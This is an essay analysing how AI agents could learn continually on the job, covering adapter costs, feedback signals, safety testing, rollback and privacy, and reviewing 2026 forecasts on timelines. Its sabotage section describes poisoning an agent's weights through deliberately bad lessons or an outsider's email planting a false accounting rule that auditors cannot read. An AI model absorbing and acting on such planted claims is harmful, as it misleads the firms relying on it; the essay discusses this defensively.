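A company that wants an agent to learn one customer's rules must first decide which lessons belong in the weights. Arjun Karanam, a founder of Trajectory, which sells software for this purpose, offers a rule of thumb in Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*. Something useful to everyone, such as how to operate a tool that keeps failing, should go into the shared model. A passing fact, such as a company leaving the stock exchange, or one user's dislike of a feature belongs in the harness. Between these two levels, he expects more learning for individual organisations. Another start-up, Engram, wants to go further and put a team's knowledge directly into the weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

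Suppose a provider gives each of a million users an adapter and updates it every night. Each adapter has 1% as many weights as the model, stored at 16 bits each, so a base model of eight billion weights needs about 160 megabytes per user. Storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month, and an H100 processor costs $2.50 an hour. The estimated cost of an update is based on Zweiger and colleagues, who made and tested 750 updates to a model of about that size in about six hours on two H100s, or 0.016 processor-hours per update. The second column assumes that everything grows in proportion to the size of the model.

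| | 8 billion weights | 800 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter for each user | 160 megabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Storage for a million users | 160 terabytes | 16,000 terabytes |
| Storage cost per user per month | 0.3 cents | 32 cents |
| Processors needed around the clock | 670 | 67,000 |
| Update cost per user per month | $1.20 | $120 |

Storage is a solved problem for both model sizes. An ordinary subscription would cover nightly updates to the small model, but nightly updates to the large one would make sense only for an agent that does a good part of somebody's job. The prices are assumptions, and each of the 750 updates covered a single short passage. Ten lessons a night could cost ten times as much, and self-distillation would make training cost about 2.5 times as much.

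Serving the adapters efficiently also looks feasible. Each layer computes W₀x + BAx. Users share W₀, so the provider can calculate W₀x, which is most of the computation, for many of them at once and add each user's small correction BAx. At ten gigabytes a second, loading an adapter takes 16 milliseconds for the small model and 1.6 seconds for the large one, so a busy service would keep recently used adapters in memory. Google already lets business customers adapt Gemini with adapters, according to Transformer, so companies have a known solution as long as an adapter is enough.

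### Telling good feedback from bad

A provider could build all of this and still train its agents on misleading feedback. Karanam considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons very noisy, because programmers tend to accept whatever an agent does and discover the damage several changes later. He trusts edits, undone work and repeated attempts more. A correction is also more informative than an angry message, because it shows what the right answer looked like as well as that something went wrong.

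Cursor has so many interactions to average over that random mistakes largely cancel out, but a single firm produces far less evidence. Suppose 70% of an agent's edits normally survive, and a new version improves this rate by 2.28%, to 71.6%. By a statistical rule of thumb, the firm needs about 13,000 edits from each version to detect the difference reliably. An agent making 100 edits a day would take almost nine months to produce both sets. The firm would notice a disastrous update much sooner, but it couldn't tell from ordinary use whether most nightly updates had helped.

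A company can partly solve the problem for a shared model by collecting a lot of feedback, watching for strange behaviour and fixing the reward. For a single user, a clear written correction is the most promising signal, but nobody has yet shown that a model can learn reliably from a long series of such corrections by updating its weights.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Choi's warning that continued learning can invalidate earlier safety tests applies to each of Composer's five-hourly updates. In her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, AI researcher Stephanie Chan argues more broadly that many methods for making models safe and evaluating them assume a single, unchanging base model. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark on which training aligned models on one task after another weakened both their safety training and their general ability, which gives the concern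 some experimental support.

With one shared model, the developer can test every version before release, as Cursor does. At one update every five hours, a product would go through about 1,750 versions a year. If one in a thousand did serious damage that the tests missed, customers would receive one or two bad versions a year.

With a million adapters, safety testing could cost more than the updates themselves. If a thorough set of tests took one processor-hour per adapter, testing them all would cost $2.5 million a night, about 60 times as much as updating the small model. The provider could run short tests on every adapter and long ones on a sample, or restrict what an adapter can change, but either way most customers would use a model that nobody had fully tested. There is no established solution to this problem.

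Rollback is much easier. The provider can save old adapters and, if an update goes wrong, return to the last good one or remove the adapter. If it finds the fault three weeks late, going back also discards three weeks of good lessons. It could recover those by repeating the later updates without the harmful one, which at the prices above would cost less than a dollar for the small model. Identifying the harmful update could take much longer than repeating the others.

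### Secrets, deletion and sabotage

Separate adapters also help with privacy. When a customer leaves, the provider deletes that customer's adapter and records. If one employee withdraws their data, the provider can rebuild the firm's adapter from the other employees' data. Removing a customer's data from a shared model is harder, because it may have influenced thousands of later updates. To be certain the data's influence is gone, the provider has to go back to a version from before the data arrived.

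Many software companies have promised not to train on their customers' data. Karanam suggests generating artificial data with the same statistical patterns and training on that instead. This could work for general habits, such as how accountants lay out a spreadsheet, but it seems less likely to work for a confidential rule, because any artificial data good enough to teach the rule would also reveal it.

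Users may also teach an agent bad lessons on purpose. If each user has a separate adapter, a malicious user mostly harms their own copy. With a shared model, the harm could reach everyone. But one person has little influence on an update drawn from billions of tokens, so an attacker would need many accounts or an unusually effective trick. Office agents also read material from outsiders. If a supplier's email claims that refunds now count as sales, training on the inbox could put that claim into the agent's weights, where an auditor couldn't simply read it. Companies can limit learning to trusted people and test the updated model, but these defences are partial, and attackers will look for whatever the tests miss.

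### When the base model changes

An adapter is a set of corrections to one particular model. If the provider switches to a model with different weights, the old corrections no longer apply and may not even fit. Tablan and colleagues showed that notes don't have this problem by having two models read each other's. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same base model as Composer 2, so Cursor could keep much of its earlier work, but it is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

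The obvious solution is to keep the experience and train a new adapter on it. Repeating a year of nightly updates would cost about $15 per user for the small model and $1,500 for the large one. But the provider may be able to train on the whole year's lessons together instead, which avoids much of the forgetting that comes from learning in sequence. When Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on 200 passages together, it still answered 43.8% of questions correctly, compared with 47.0% when it learned each passage separately.

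A provider that rebuilt every adapter with each new base model, perhaps three times a year, would need its agents to withstand only about 120 nightly updates in a row. That is far fewer than a career's worth, but still six times the twenty facts that already caused serious forgetting. The provider would also have to store all its customers' experience, which makes their privacy harder to protect, and check that each new adapter had learned the same lessons as the old one.

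### Whether this adds up to a decade

Companies already know how to do most of what storage, serving and rollback require. Separate adapters make deletion and moving to a new base model manageable, provided customers let the provider keep their records. A well-funded company could probably build all of this within two or three years. The harder problems are learning from a few noisy corrections, keeping hundreds of lessons intact, testing a million different models and resisting sabotage. These are research problems as much as engineering ones, and no experiment so far gives a good basis for estimating when they will be solved. But separate teams can work on them at the same time, so the number of problems alone doesn't imply a ten-year wait.

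Karpathy's estimate looks more plausible for an agent that must learn safely and unsupervised from anyone in any office, because the solution to each of these problems would have to work well over 99% of the time. It looks too long for narrower uses. A coding model shared by all its customers already learns from its work, and a firm could probably use an adapter that learns from approved corrections years before 2035.

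People who expect faster progress can also argue, as Greenblatt did, that developers have had easier gains to pursue, and some of those are still available without changing any weights. In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 398 tasks of several kinds and used a router to sort their past experience into groups, so that each task drew only on relevant history. Compared with keeping one long history for all tasks, this improved results with all four models tested and cut the estimated cost by 65% to 72%. If companies can get improvements like that from better record-keeping, the slow progress of weight learning is weak evidence of how hard it is.

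The same argument gives companies a reason to keep postponing weight updates. A product manager who can improve an agent this month by reorganising its notes has little incentive to maintain a million changing models and deal with the testing and legal questions they bring. Weight learning for individual customers could therefore arrive late even if it is easier than Karpathy thinks.

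## Forecasts made in 2026

Few people in 2026 gave a date for continual learning itself. Most predicted larger achievements that seem to require it, such as AI that can do any office job, with dates from 2027 to 2040. The two main exceptions were Mowshowitz and a small group of AI safety researchers who answered a survey on the subject. Mowshowitz wrote in February that he expected skills and context to be good enough, and that this would be clear within the year.

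### What seven researchers expected within three years

The survey's organisers were writing a series of essays on continual learning. Ten people responded, and one asked not to have their answers published. The other nine included doctoral students and staff of Redwood Research and of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The organisers described the survey as fairly low-effort.

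In one survey, seven people estimated the chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50%, and three of those put it below 30%. On each of the survey's three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. One respondent expected a wait of 10 to 15 years.

Seven answers are weak evidence of what the field expects. Even if the organisers had picked these people at random, the share of all such researchers who would answer below 50% could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

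Respondents also interpreted the question differently. The survey defined a continual learner as an agent that makes lasting updates during deployment, learns new abilities efficiently from them, and keeps the abilities it had. In two comments, respondents objected that this definition seemed to require changes to the weights and to exclude a model that writes skills for itself. Another respondent found the definition too loose for any prediction. Another thought AI companies might be much closer to continual learning than the organisers imagined, because the companies' internal agents may already share code and skill files. That sharing meets the definition only if stored text counts as a lasting update.

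The wording of the question can change a forecast considerably. One respondent gave 40% for widespread agents but would have given about 65% for working prototypes that cost, reliability or security keeps out of widespread use. Taken literally, these are separate outcomes whose probabilities add up to 105%, so the 65% must include the cases in which the agents do become widespread. That leaves 25 points for agents that work but that few people can use, and implies that a working prototype has about a 62% chance (40 ÷ 65) of becoming widespread in the same three years. If nobody else changed their answer, asking about prototypes would have reduced the number of respondents below 50% from five to four.

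Another respondent suggested that companies have held back because they can't predict what users will write, so they can't control what a model would learn from it. This is the same sabotage problem, and better learning algorithms would not solve it.

Six people also estimated the chance that the first transformative AI would learn continually. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that can do the work of most full-time jobs, or of jobs that earn more than half of the world's wages. Four gave more than 50%, and three of those gave more than 70%. Most respondents apparently saw continual learning as part of the route to very capable AI, though most doubted that it would be widespread by about 2029.

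### Faster releases as a form of continual learning

Three people who build models discussed the question in September. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, interviewed John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, the critic of training environments whom Patel had quoted in December, who is chief technology officer at Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten. (Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems.)

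Patel asked them what the likeliest technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. Millidge described a scenario he thought unlikely, in which AI does extremely well at anything people turn into a benchmark or a training environment but can't carry this over to real work, and continual learning turns out to be "super hard and impossible".

This is weaker than a forecast that researchers will solve continual learning by 2036, because his scenario requires both that continual learning remains unsolved and that models can't cope with real work without it. If Millidge gave the scenario a 10% chance, for example, he could still give continual learning a 30% chance of remaining unsolved, as long as he thought models would cope anyway in two-thirds of those cases.

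Schulman described a cycle in which each new model amazes people and then starts to seem dumb after a month or so, and he thought it was hard to say how many more times this would repeat. He thought the models' weak judgement and inability to check their own work would keep limiting them, much as Greenblatt had argued in 2025.

In *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), a Chinese-language account of the discussion, Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦) reports Charlie O'Neill's claim that when a developer keeps making small updates for one company, both ordinary fine-tuning and on-policy distillation lead to catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of updates. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so the model keeps more of its general ability but can't take in much new knowledge. Zhang reports no measurements to support this. If O'Neill is right, nightly updates would ruin an agent within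 a year or two, but a provider that rebuilt its adapters with every new base model, after about 120 updates, might narrowly avoid catastrophic forgetting.

Millidge added that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, which is why developers train a new one. The three expected the time between new models to shrink from three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved.

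None of this comes with a date. If developers halved the interval between releases every year, they would reach weekly releases in a little under four years, daily ones in six and a half, and hourly ones in eleven, or about 2037. That rate is hypothetical, and developers who automate more of their own work could go much faster. Cursor already updates Composer every five hours, though each update starts from the previous version rather than a new base model. Neither these updates nor hourly releases of a shared model would teach the model one customer's refund rule.

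The discussion closed with quick predictions. According to Zhang, all three found it credible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years. Her article's summary gives one to two years for AI that can work as an all-round white-collar worker, and three to five for AI that surpasses the best human experts. Schulman estimated that AI would beat top experts at all intellectual work done on a computer in three to four years, which means late 2029 or 2030.

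These researchers forecast an AI agent that can do all-round office work by 2028, which is hard to reconcile with models forgetting after a few hundred updates. They expect either that such an agent will manage with notes and frequent new models, or that someone will fix the forgetting within two years.

### Proposals for a different kind of learner

Charlie O'Neill answered the 2036 question by saying that today's approach, a Transformer trained with reinforcement learning, may be far from the best learner a chip could run. He compared AI progress to Moore's law, the long, fairly steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which depended on many separate inventions. AI might likewise need inventions that current AI can't produce, in which case progress would stall.

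Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed one such invention in March 2026. Their design, as described in The Indian Express article *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, has three parts. System A learns by observing and predicting, as language models do in training. It handles large amounts of data well but can't tell correlation from causation. System B learns from the real consequences of its actions, but needs a huge number of attempts. System M monitors signals such as prediction errors and uncertainty, and selects what to focus on and which kind of learning to use.

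An assistant built this way might use System A to learn from old sales reports how the firm usually presents its figures, and System B to learn from corrections to its own reports. When it came across an unexpected refund rule, System M would decide whether to look up the policy, ask somebody or try again. Today, engineers make most of these decisions when they choose a model's training data and methods.

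System M would stay fixed during an agent's working life. Developers would improve it beforehand by running millions of simulated agents through whole lifetimes and selecting those that learned quickly in unfamiliar surroundings. If each lifetime took the 3 × 10²³ FLOP that Greenblatt estimated for a human brain, a million lifetimes would take 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 300 times the largest training run he expected companies to do soon. Shorter lives and smaller agents would need less computation, but the researchers also want simulators that run faster than real time with realistic physics and social behaviour. Sutton and Javed would probably object to the simulators, since they call synthetic data "a big mistake" in the interview with Sequoia Capital.

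A design at this stage is a research programme and does not imply a date. The UK AI Security Institute takes a more practical approach in a paper that lists eight indicators of progress on limitations that AI may have to overcome before AGI, including continual learning after deployment. People can use such indicators to follow progress without first agreeing on how long it will take.

### Patel changes his mind

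In the first half of 2026, Patel defended roughly his old position. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he made the prediction in the title but gave no year. He also restated Lambert and Amodei's 2025 case for long context. His example was a new employee, who is often said to need six months to become productive. If a context window could hold that much experience, a model might never need to change its weights.

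The text from a thousand hours of work might almost fit in a context window already. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. A thousand hours would therefore produce two million words, or about 2.6 million tokens, while the largest windows Transformer mentioned in January held two million tokens. Video would take up far more space. A model also has to use what is in its window, and Amodei told Patel that models may get worse at long contexts if their developer trained them on short ones. Patel took this as a sign that skill at short tasks doesn't simply carry over to long ones, though he admitted he might be reading too much into the remark.

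He still thought models had to store what they learn in their weights. He argued that a cache that grows with every user would become unmanageable, and that people generalise partly because they compress what they learn. He estimated that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computation to serve users, and complained that hardly any of it helps to improve the model.

Patel also explained why building more training environments might not be enough. A thousand copies of a coding agent can attempt the same task from the same starting point, so the model can learn even if it gains very little from each attempt. Nobody can rerun a court case or an election like that. A model would need much better sample efficiency to learn such work, and he doubted that training had improved sample efficiency much. By his estimate, a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models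 train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Greenblatt had said in 2025 that AI was getting more sample-efficient, so the two disagree about the trend as well as the size of the gap.

In August, Patel described what he expected to happen once continual learning was solved, again without saying when, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He thought competition would push companies to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it in June, and a rival that released its model immediately would gain four months of learning from customers.

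He also expected large firms to benefit first if adapters prove too small to hold what a company needs to teach a model. For one recent model, he estimated that a provider gets full use of its processors only by running more than 2,400 requests through the same weights at once. A large firm could send enough requests to its own version of the model, while a single user might pay a hundred times as much for each answer. In that case, continual learning could reach large firms years before it reaches individual users.

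In November, Patel changed his forecast. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He thought AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and would then make many years' worth of progress in one year.

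Kokotajlo had made the same argument to Patel in June 2025, and that December Patel had called it very implausible that an automated researcher without basic learning abilities could solve the problem. He now thought it could. AI had recently solved famous open problems in mathematics despite its weaknesses, and he considered AI research similar because a program can check whether a new training method does better than an old one.

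Patel still didn't think current models could learn a job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor". He expected models as generally capable as people within a year of a system he loosely called GPT-7 or GPT-8. His forecast for every field includes video editing, so he has in effect moved the date at which he gives even odds of on-the-job learning from 2032 to 2030 or earlier, though he doesn't say so.

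According to an advertisement that accompanied Patel's September discussion, his team already uses an agent called Grok Bot for part of the editor's work. It suggests edits using a file of his preferences and sends him possible clips to review. This is stored-text learning, with a person checking the result. A sponsor's advertisement is poor evidence of quality, and two months later Patel still said he had no AI editor.

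One listener, Cindy Wu, objected that finding a good measure of progress is most of the work. Patel answered that researchers could measure learning directly, for instance by how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. This would favor methods with higher sample efficiency, and a method that worked for games might well work elsewhere, as the Transformer did after its success in translation. But a researcher can restart a game thousands of times, and many jobs can't be restarted that way.

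### Dates that depend on automated research

Patel was one of several people who shortened their timelines that autumn, after METR spent three months inside Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a summary of the results by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

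A rough calculation shows what this could mean for Patel's original date. From November 2026 to the middle of 2032 is about 5.6 years. If research on continual learning sped up by the same factor and stayed at that speed, the date would move as follows:

| Speed of research | Years needed | New date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 4.3 | early 2031 |
| 2 times | 2.8 | autumn 2029 |
| 3 times | 1.9 | autumn 2028 |

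Patel's new forecast therefore doesn't require an explosive acceleration, but a date in 2027 does. The calculation assumes that Anthropic's gains, which METR found on well-defined tasks, also apply to a problem that people still struggle to define. It also assumes that the 2032 date didn't already allow for faster research.

The AI Futures Project went further than Patel. Its forecasters now expect an AI better than human researchers at all AI research in 2027; Lifland's median was previously about 2030. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of the superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 is somewhat less than even, and warns that some people are overreacting.

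Kokotajlo came closest to forecasting continual learning itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he said AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He expected weaknesses such as poor sample efficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" after that, leaving AI that learns fast and flexibly from all kinds of experience. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that better AI researchers could achieve so much with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. His median date for full automation was 2040.

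### The forecasts side by side

| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | What would count | Forecast | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Mowshowitz | Skills and context good enough in practice | Clear within the year | Writes a newsletter on AI |
| Not stated | Seven survey respondents | Widespread agents that learn continually | Five of seven below 50% within three years | Study AI safety |
| Not stated | One survey respondent | Working prototypes of such agents | 65% within three years | Studies AI safety |
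| September | Schulman, Millidge and Charlie O'Neill | An all-round white-collar worker | One to two years | Work for companies that build or train models |
| September | Schulman | Better than top experts at all intellectual work on a computer | Three to four years | Chief scientist of an AI company |
| November | Patel | As good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 | Hosts a podcast with AI companies among its sponsors |
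| November | AI Futures Project | Automation of all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Known for *AI 2027*, wants development to slow down |
| November | Kokotajlo | Fast, flexible learning from all kinds of experience | Soon after automated AI research, which is slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Co-wrote *AI 2027*, wants development to slow down |
| November | Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Works at Google DeepMind |

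The forecasts range from early 2027 to 2041, including the survey respondent who expected to wait 10 to 15 years. Grouping them by what they count as continual learning narrows the range a lot for those that accept stored text, and much less for the rest. Mowshowitz's one-year forecast and Lambert's 18-month forecast from August 2025 both end around February 2027. The survey respondents all had the same definition, but two gave at least even odds of continual learning by about 2029, while another expected nothing before 2036.

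The forecasts for office and expert work still range from 2027 to 2040, but all except Erdil's fall between 2027 and 2030. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Patel and the AI Futures Project relied on the same METR report, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel with his essay.

Erdil is also closer to the others than his date suggests, because full automation may include physical work. On the narrower question of whether AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, he gives a probability of about 20% and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. A 20% chance before 2029 is compatible with a median of 2040, and the two agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different. They disagree mainly about how much automated research can achieve without more chips and data.

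## How the forecasts had fared by December 2026

Of the forecasts made in 2025 that continual learning would be solved, only Douglas's was for 2026. Mowshowitz's forecast, made in February 2026, runs to about the same date. With a few weeks left, both look fairly accurate if notes and skills count as learning, and much less accurate if they don't. The main forecasts by Kokotajlo, Patel and Karpathy run to 2028 or later, so it is too early to judge them.

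### Douglas's satisfying solution

Douglas was less certain than the usual quotation suggests. His full sentence includes "probably", which Transformer leaves out, so a missed forecast wouldn't prove he had judged the odds badly. He also didn't say how to test the forecast, and the verdict is different for each of the three meanings of "solved".

If useful learning from stored text was enough to fulfill the prediction, Douglas was mostly right. In the banking trial, an agent that kept notes on its corrections solved twice as many tasks by the fourth attempt as one without a memory. In other trials, notes made agents worse at unrelated tasks, so a strict judge might still call the prediction wrong. This reading also makes the prediction rather easy to fulfill, because ChatGPT could already remember things between chats when Douglas made his forecast. The advances of 2026 improved a kind of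 learning that users already had.

Deployed agents still could not reliably learn by updating their weights, although two announcements in the autumn described work that came closer. On 27 October, two of the researchers behind HOPE presented a sleep phase in which a language model works new facts into what it already knows. Karpathy had said a year earlier that models lacked such a step. Google Research's *The sleep framework* claims that the method reduces forgetting, but describes today's models as "largely static" once deployed. The method is still research and does not amount to a solution in products, and the paper's description of today's models counts against Douglas's forecast.

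The other announcement came from Trajectory, the start-up that Arjun Karanam helped to found, which has opened its training platform to the public, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. A customer chooses an open model, connects the platform to its work software and collects data on how well the model performs. The platform then retrains the model automatically. Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models the details of analysing contracts and valuing companies. A firm can therefore buy weight learning for its own work, which goes further than Composer, where all users share one set of weights. But the article gives no figures for how much these models gain or forget over many updates, so it does not yet show that the platform is reliable.

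Human-level on-the-job learning did not arrive either. Patel had been looking for an AI video editor since at least 2025, and in November 2026 he still didn't have one.

Neither Douglas nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether the prediction came true. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* placed a Claude that continuously improves Claude in a future stage dated "20XX?". Building new models is different from learning a job, so this doesn't settle what the company thinks of Douglas's prediction.

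Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. If anything reverses these verdicts before January, it will therefore probably come from another company or be a new feature for an existing model.

### Whether notes proved good enough

Mowshowitz predicted that skills and context would meet most of the need for continual learning, that the result would be "plenty good enough", and that this would be clear within the year. His deadline may have been the end of 2026 or February 2027.

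He has been right about the method so far, since the leading agents keep what they learn mainly as text. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, gave an example in the same month as the forecast. When he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to plan a complex project, it would search his older projects for similar problems. It might mention that a dataset had needed an extra cleaning step two months before, and allow for that in the new plan. Ball thought an engineer would learn such details over days to months, and concluded that models could do it without a breakthrough. Ball's example comes from software, where most of a person's past work is already stored as text.

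Some models have also become better at ignoring notes they don't need. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes leaving an irrelevant note about an apple in the context window. Claude ignored it, while Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. The essay predicted that notes and memory would become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027". This forecast was more modest than Mowshowitz's, and the year's trials support it.

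Whether text is good enough depends on the job. It often works for an explicit rule that comes up every week, but nobody has shown that it works for choosing podcast clips. Mowshowitz's forecast doesn't require reliable weight learning, because he expected companies to manage without it. The forecast would be wrong if "good enough" meant as good as a human employee, but he probably meant a lower standard.

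Mowshowitz's claim that the matter is clear has fared worst. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a post from the end of May 2026, the researcher Andrew Lampinen described a growing sense that continual learning is among the largest gaps between people and AI. Google's researchers were still working on the weights in October, and investors had just put $45 million into Trajectory, an 18-person company. All of them may be mistaken, but the matter isn't clear when they disagree so much with Mowshowitz.

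Lambert forecast that memory would start to seem magical within 18 months, a period that also ends in February 2027. Ball's reaction is roughly what Lambert predicted. Because "magical" describes how a user feels, the forecast can hold for Ball even if it fails for Patel.

### An agent that does the taxes

Douglas made another forecast for 2026 with Trenton Bricken. They told Patel in 2025 that they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026, and they gave a fairly concrete test. A user could say "Go do my taxes," and the agent would search email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, write to anyone who owed an invoice, and decide which purchases were business expenses. It would ask for approval in doubtful cases and send the form to the US tax authority.

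Patel bet against it for three reasons. An agent might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job properly, reading a screen takes more computation than reading text, and developers had no data on computer use comparable to the text on the internet. He quoted the company Mechanize, which compared the problem to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. He conceded that models might already know a lot about how programs work, or might build their own practice programs. But he thought computer use in 2025 was at about the stage language models had reached with GPT-2, four years before GPT-4. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, and put the chance of a working tax agent by 2028 at 50%.

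Patel appears to have been right on this forecast, although the evidence is indirect. On the Continual Learning Exam, which also involves files, email and Slack, the best system completed 28 of 120 tasks. An agent that could reliably finish a week-long office project should have done much better, even though the exam is marked strictly and requires professional knowledge that a small firm's tax return doesn't. A company may have a good tax agent that it hasn't tested in public, so this verdict is less firm than the one on human-level learning.

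A tax agent wouldn't have to learn continually, since it could do one return well and forget it. Douglas's tax forecast is useful mainly as a check on his sense of timing. A miss would suggest that his dates run early, but only slightly, because both forecasts depend on how fast agents improve at long jobs with few clear results.

### What Karpathy changed his mind about

In October 2025 Karpathy mostly used AI to complete code as he typed. Agents helped him with routine code but not with nanochat, and he called the industry's results "slop". *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) reports that on 26 December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In late February, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By March he doubted that he had typed a line of code since December,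 according to Dhaka's podcast notes in *The Loopy Era of AI* (2026).

He also had agents work on improving nanochat itself. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that they ran 700 experiments in two days. By Karpathy's account, only about 20 of the changes (3%) improved the model. The agent could still make progress because it could test each change automatically and discard the failures. Five months earlier, Karpathy had given the agents' trouble with unfamiliar code as one reason for expecting slow progress in AI research. That reason is now weaker, though improving a finished program is easier than writing it.

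Karpathy still saw serious weaknesses. In a spring interview summarised in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (Dubach, 2026), he found it insane that a model able to restructure 100,000 lines of code would tell him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. Some of the agents' code gave him "a little bit of a heart attack" because it was bloated and brittle. In an app he had built, an agent matched payments to accounts by email address, which failed for anyone who used two addresses. He thought people still had to decide what to build and check that the design made sense.

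In these statements he revised his opinion of coding agents, which he had already rated above other kinds in October, but not his forecast of a decade. He came closer to discussing continual learning in February, when he praised OpenClaw and similar personal agents for improving how agents handle context and "a kind of persistence". He was describing software around the model, and he was wary of running OpenClaw himself. In October he had complained that he couldn't tell an agent something once and rely on it to remember, and he did not say that this had changed.

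In May Karpathy joined Anthropic, where he is setting up a team that uses Claude to speed up the first stage of model training, according to The Decoder's *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI*. He had written in March that researchers outside the leading companies gradually lose touch with what is possible, while those inside can't speak freely. If he was right, he now has better information about his forecast of a decade but less freedom to share it, so his silence doesn't show that he still believes the forecast.

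### Forecasts that are not due yet

The forecasts of Kokotajlo (end of 2028), Patel (2032) and Karpathy (a decade) are all consistent with there being no human-level learning in 2026. If each forecaster had assumed a constant yearly chance of a solution, and Karpathy's decade was a median, Kokotajlo would have given a 74% chance of no solution by December 2026, Patel 86% and Karpathy 92%. That outcome was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely under Karpathy's forecast as under Kokotajlo's. The real difference is even smaller, because Kokotajlo expected most of the progress to come in 2028.

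Kokotajlo described earlier stages. If his forecast is on course, companies should by now be training models every week, and soon every day, on data that increasingly comes from real work. A clumsy general solution to continual learning should follow in early 2027. Composer is ahead of that schedule, with an update every five hours, but it is one product for one kind of work. At Anthropic, three unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That is roughly one every six weeks, much slower than the weekly pace Kokotajlo forecast.

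His forecast also depends on AI speeding up research, and the evidence for that has strengthened. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

These figures allow a rough check. Patel's 2032 was about seven years, or 84 months, away when he chose it. If research on continual learning had sped up as much as Anthropic's scores, it would have made about 31 months of that progress by December 2026 (4 months at the old pace and 14 at 1.9 times the old pace). The other 53 would have to fit into the 25 months that remain before the end of 2028:

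53 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.1

Research would have to average 2.1 times the old pace, only slightly faster than Anthropic's current pace. An estimate that counts the acceleration only from November 2026 leaves out what researchers had already gained, so it puts the same progress in autumn 2029.

As in that estimate, the weak point is the assumption that research on continual learning sped up as much as progress on the well-specified tasks METR measured. Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, a figure METR called unreliable. If the figure is accurate, most of the extra output did not turn into faster progress, because the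 company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

Companies may also slow down deliberately. Anthropic has moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on later models. If such a model arrived every six weeks, Anthropic's researchers would be using an older one a third of the time. If one arrived every week, they would always have to wait at least another week to use the newest. CNA reports that Amodei intends the wait as a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and Kokotajlo's date depends on that self-improvement.

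Patel's original forecast implied that flawed early versions would be on sale by now while the full ability was still missing, and that is roughly the case. In December 2025 he also predicted that in 2026 companies would release something they called continual learning, and Trajectory's platform qualifies if a start-up counts. He has since moved his date forward from 2032.

Agents still need supervision in most office work, which is consistent with Karpathy's forecast of a decade. He also expected three to five major changes to how models learn. Self-distillation may be the first, since Cursor already uses a version of it. Coding agents improved much faster than his forecast suggests. Coding was the easiest work for agents to improve at, because a program can run their code and check whether it succeeded.

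| Forecast | Criterion | Due | Evidence by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas | "Satisfying" solution, if stored text counts | End of 2026 | Notes help with explicit rules that recur, but can harm other work | Mostly met |
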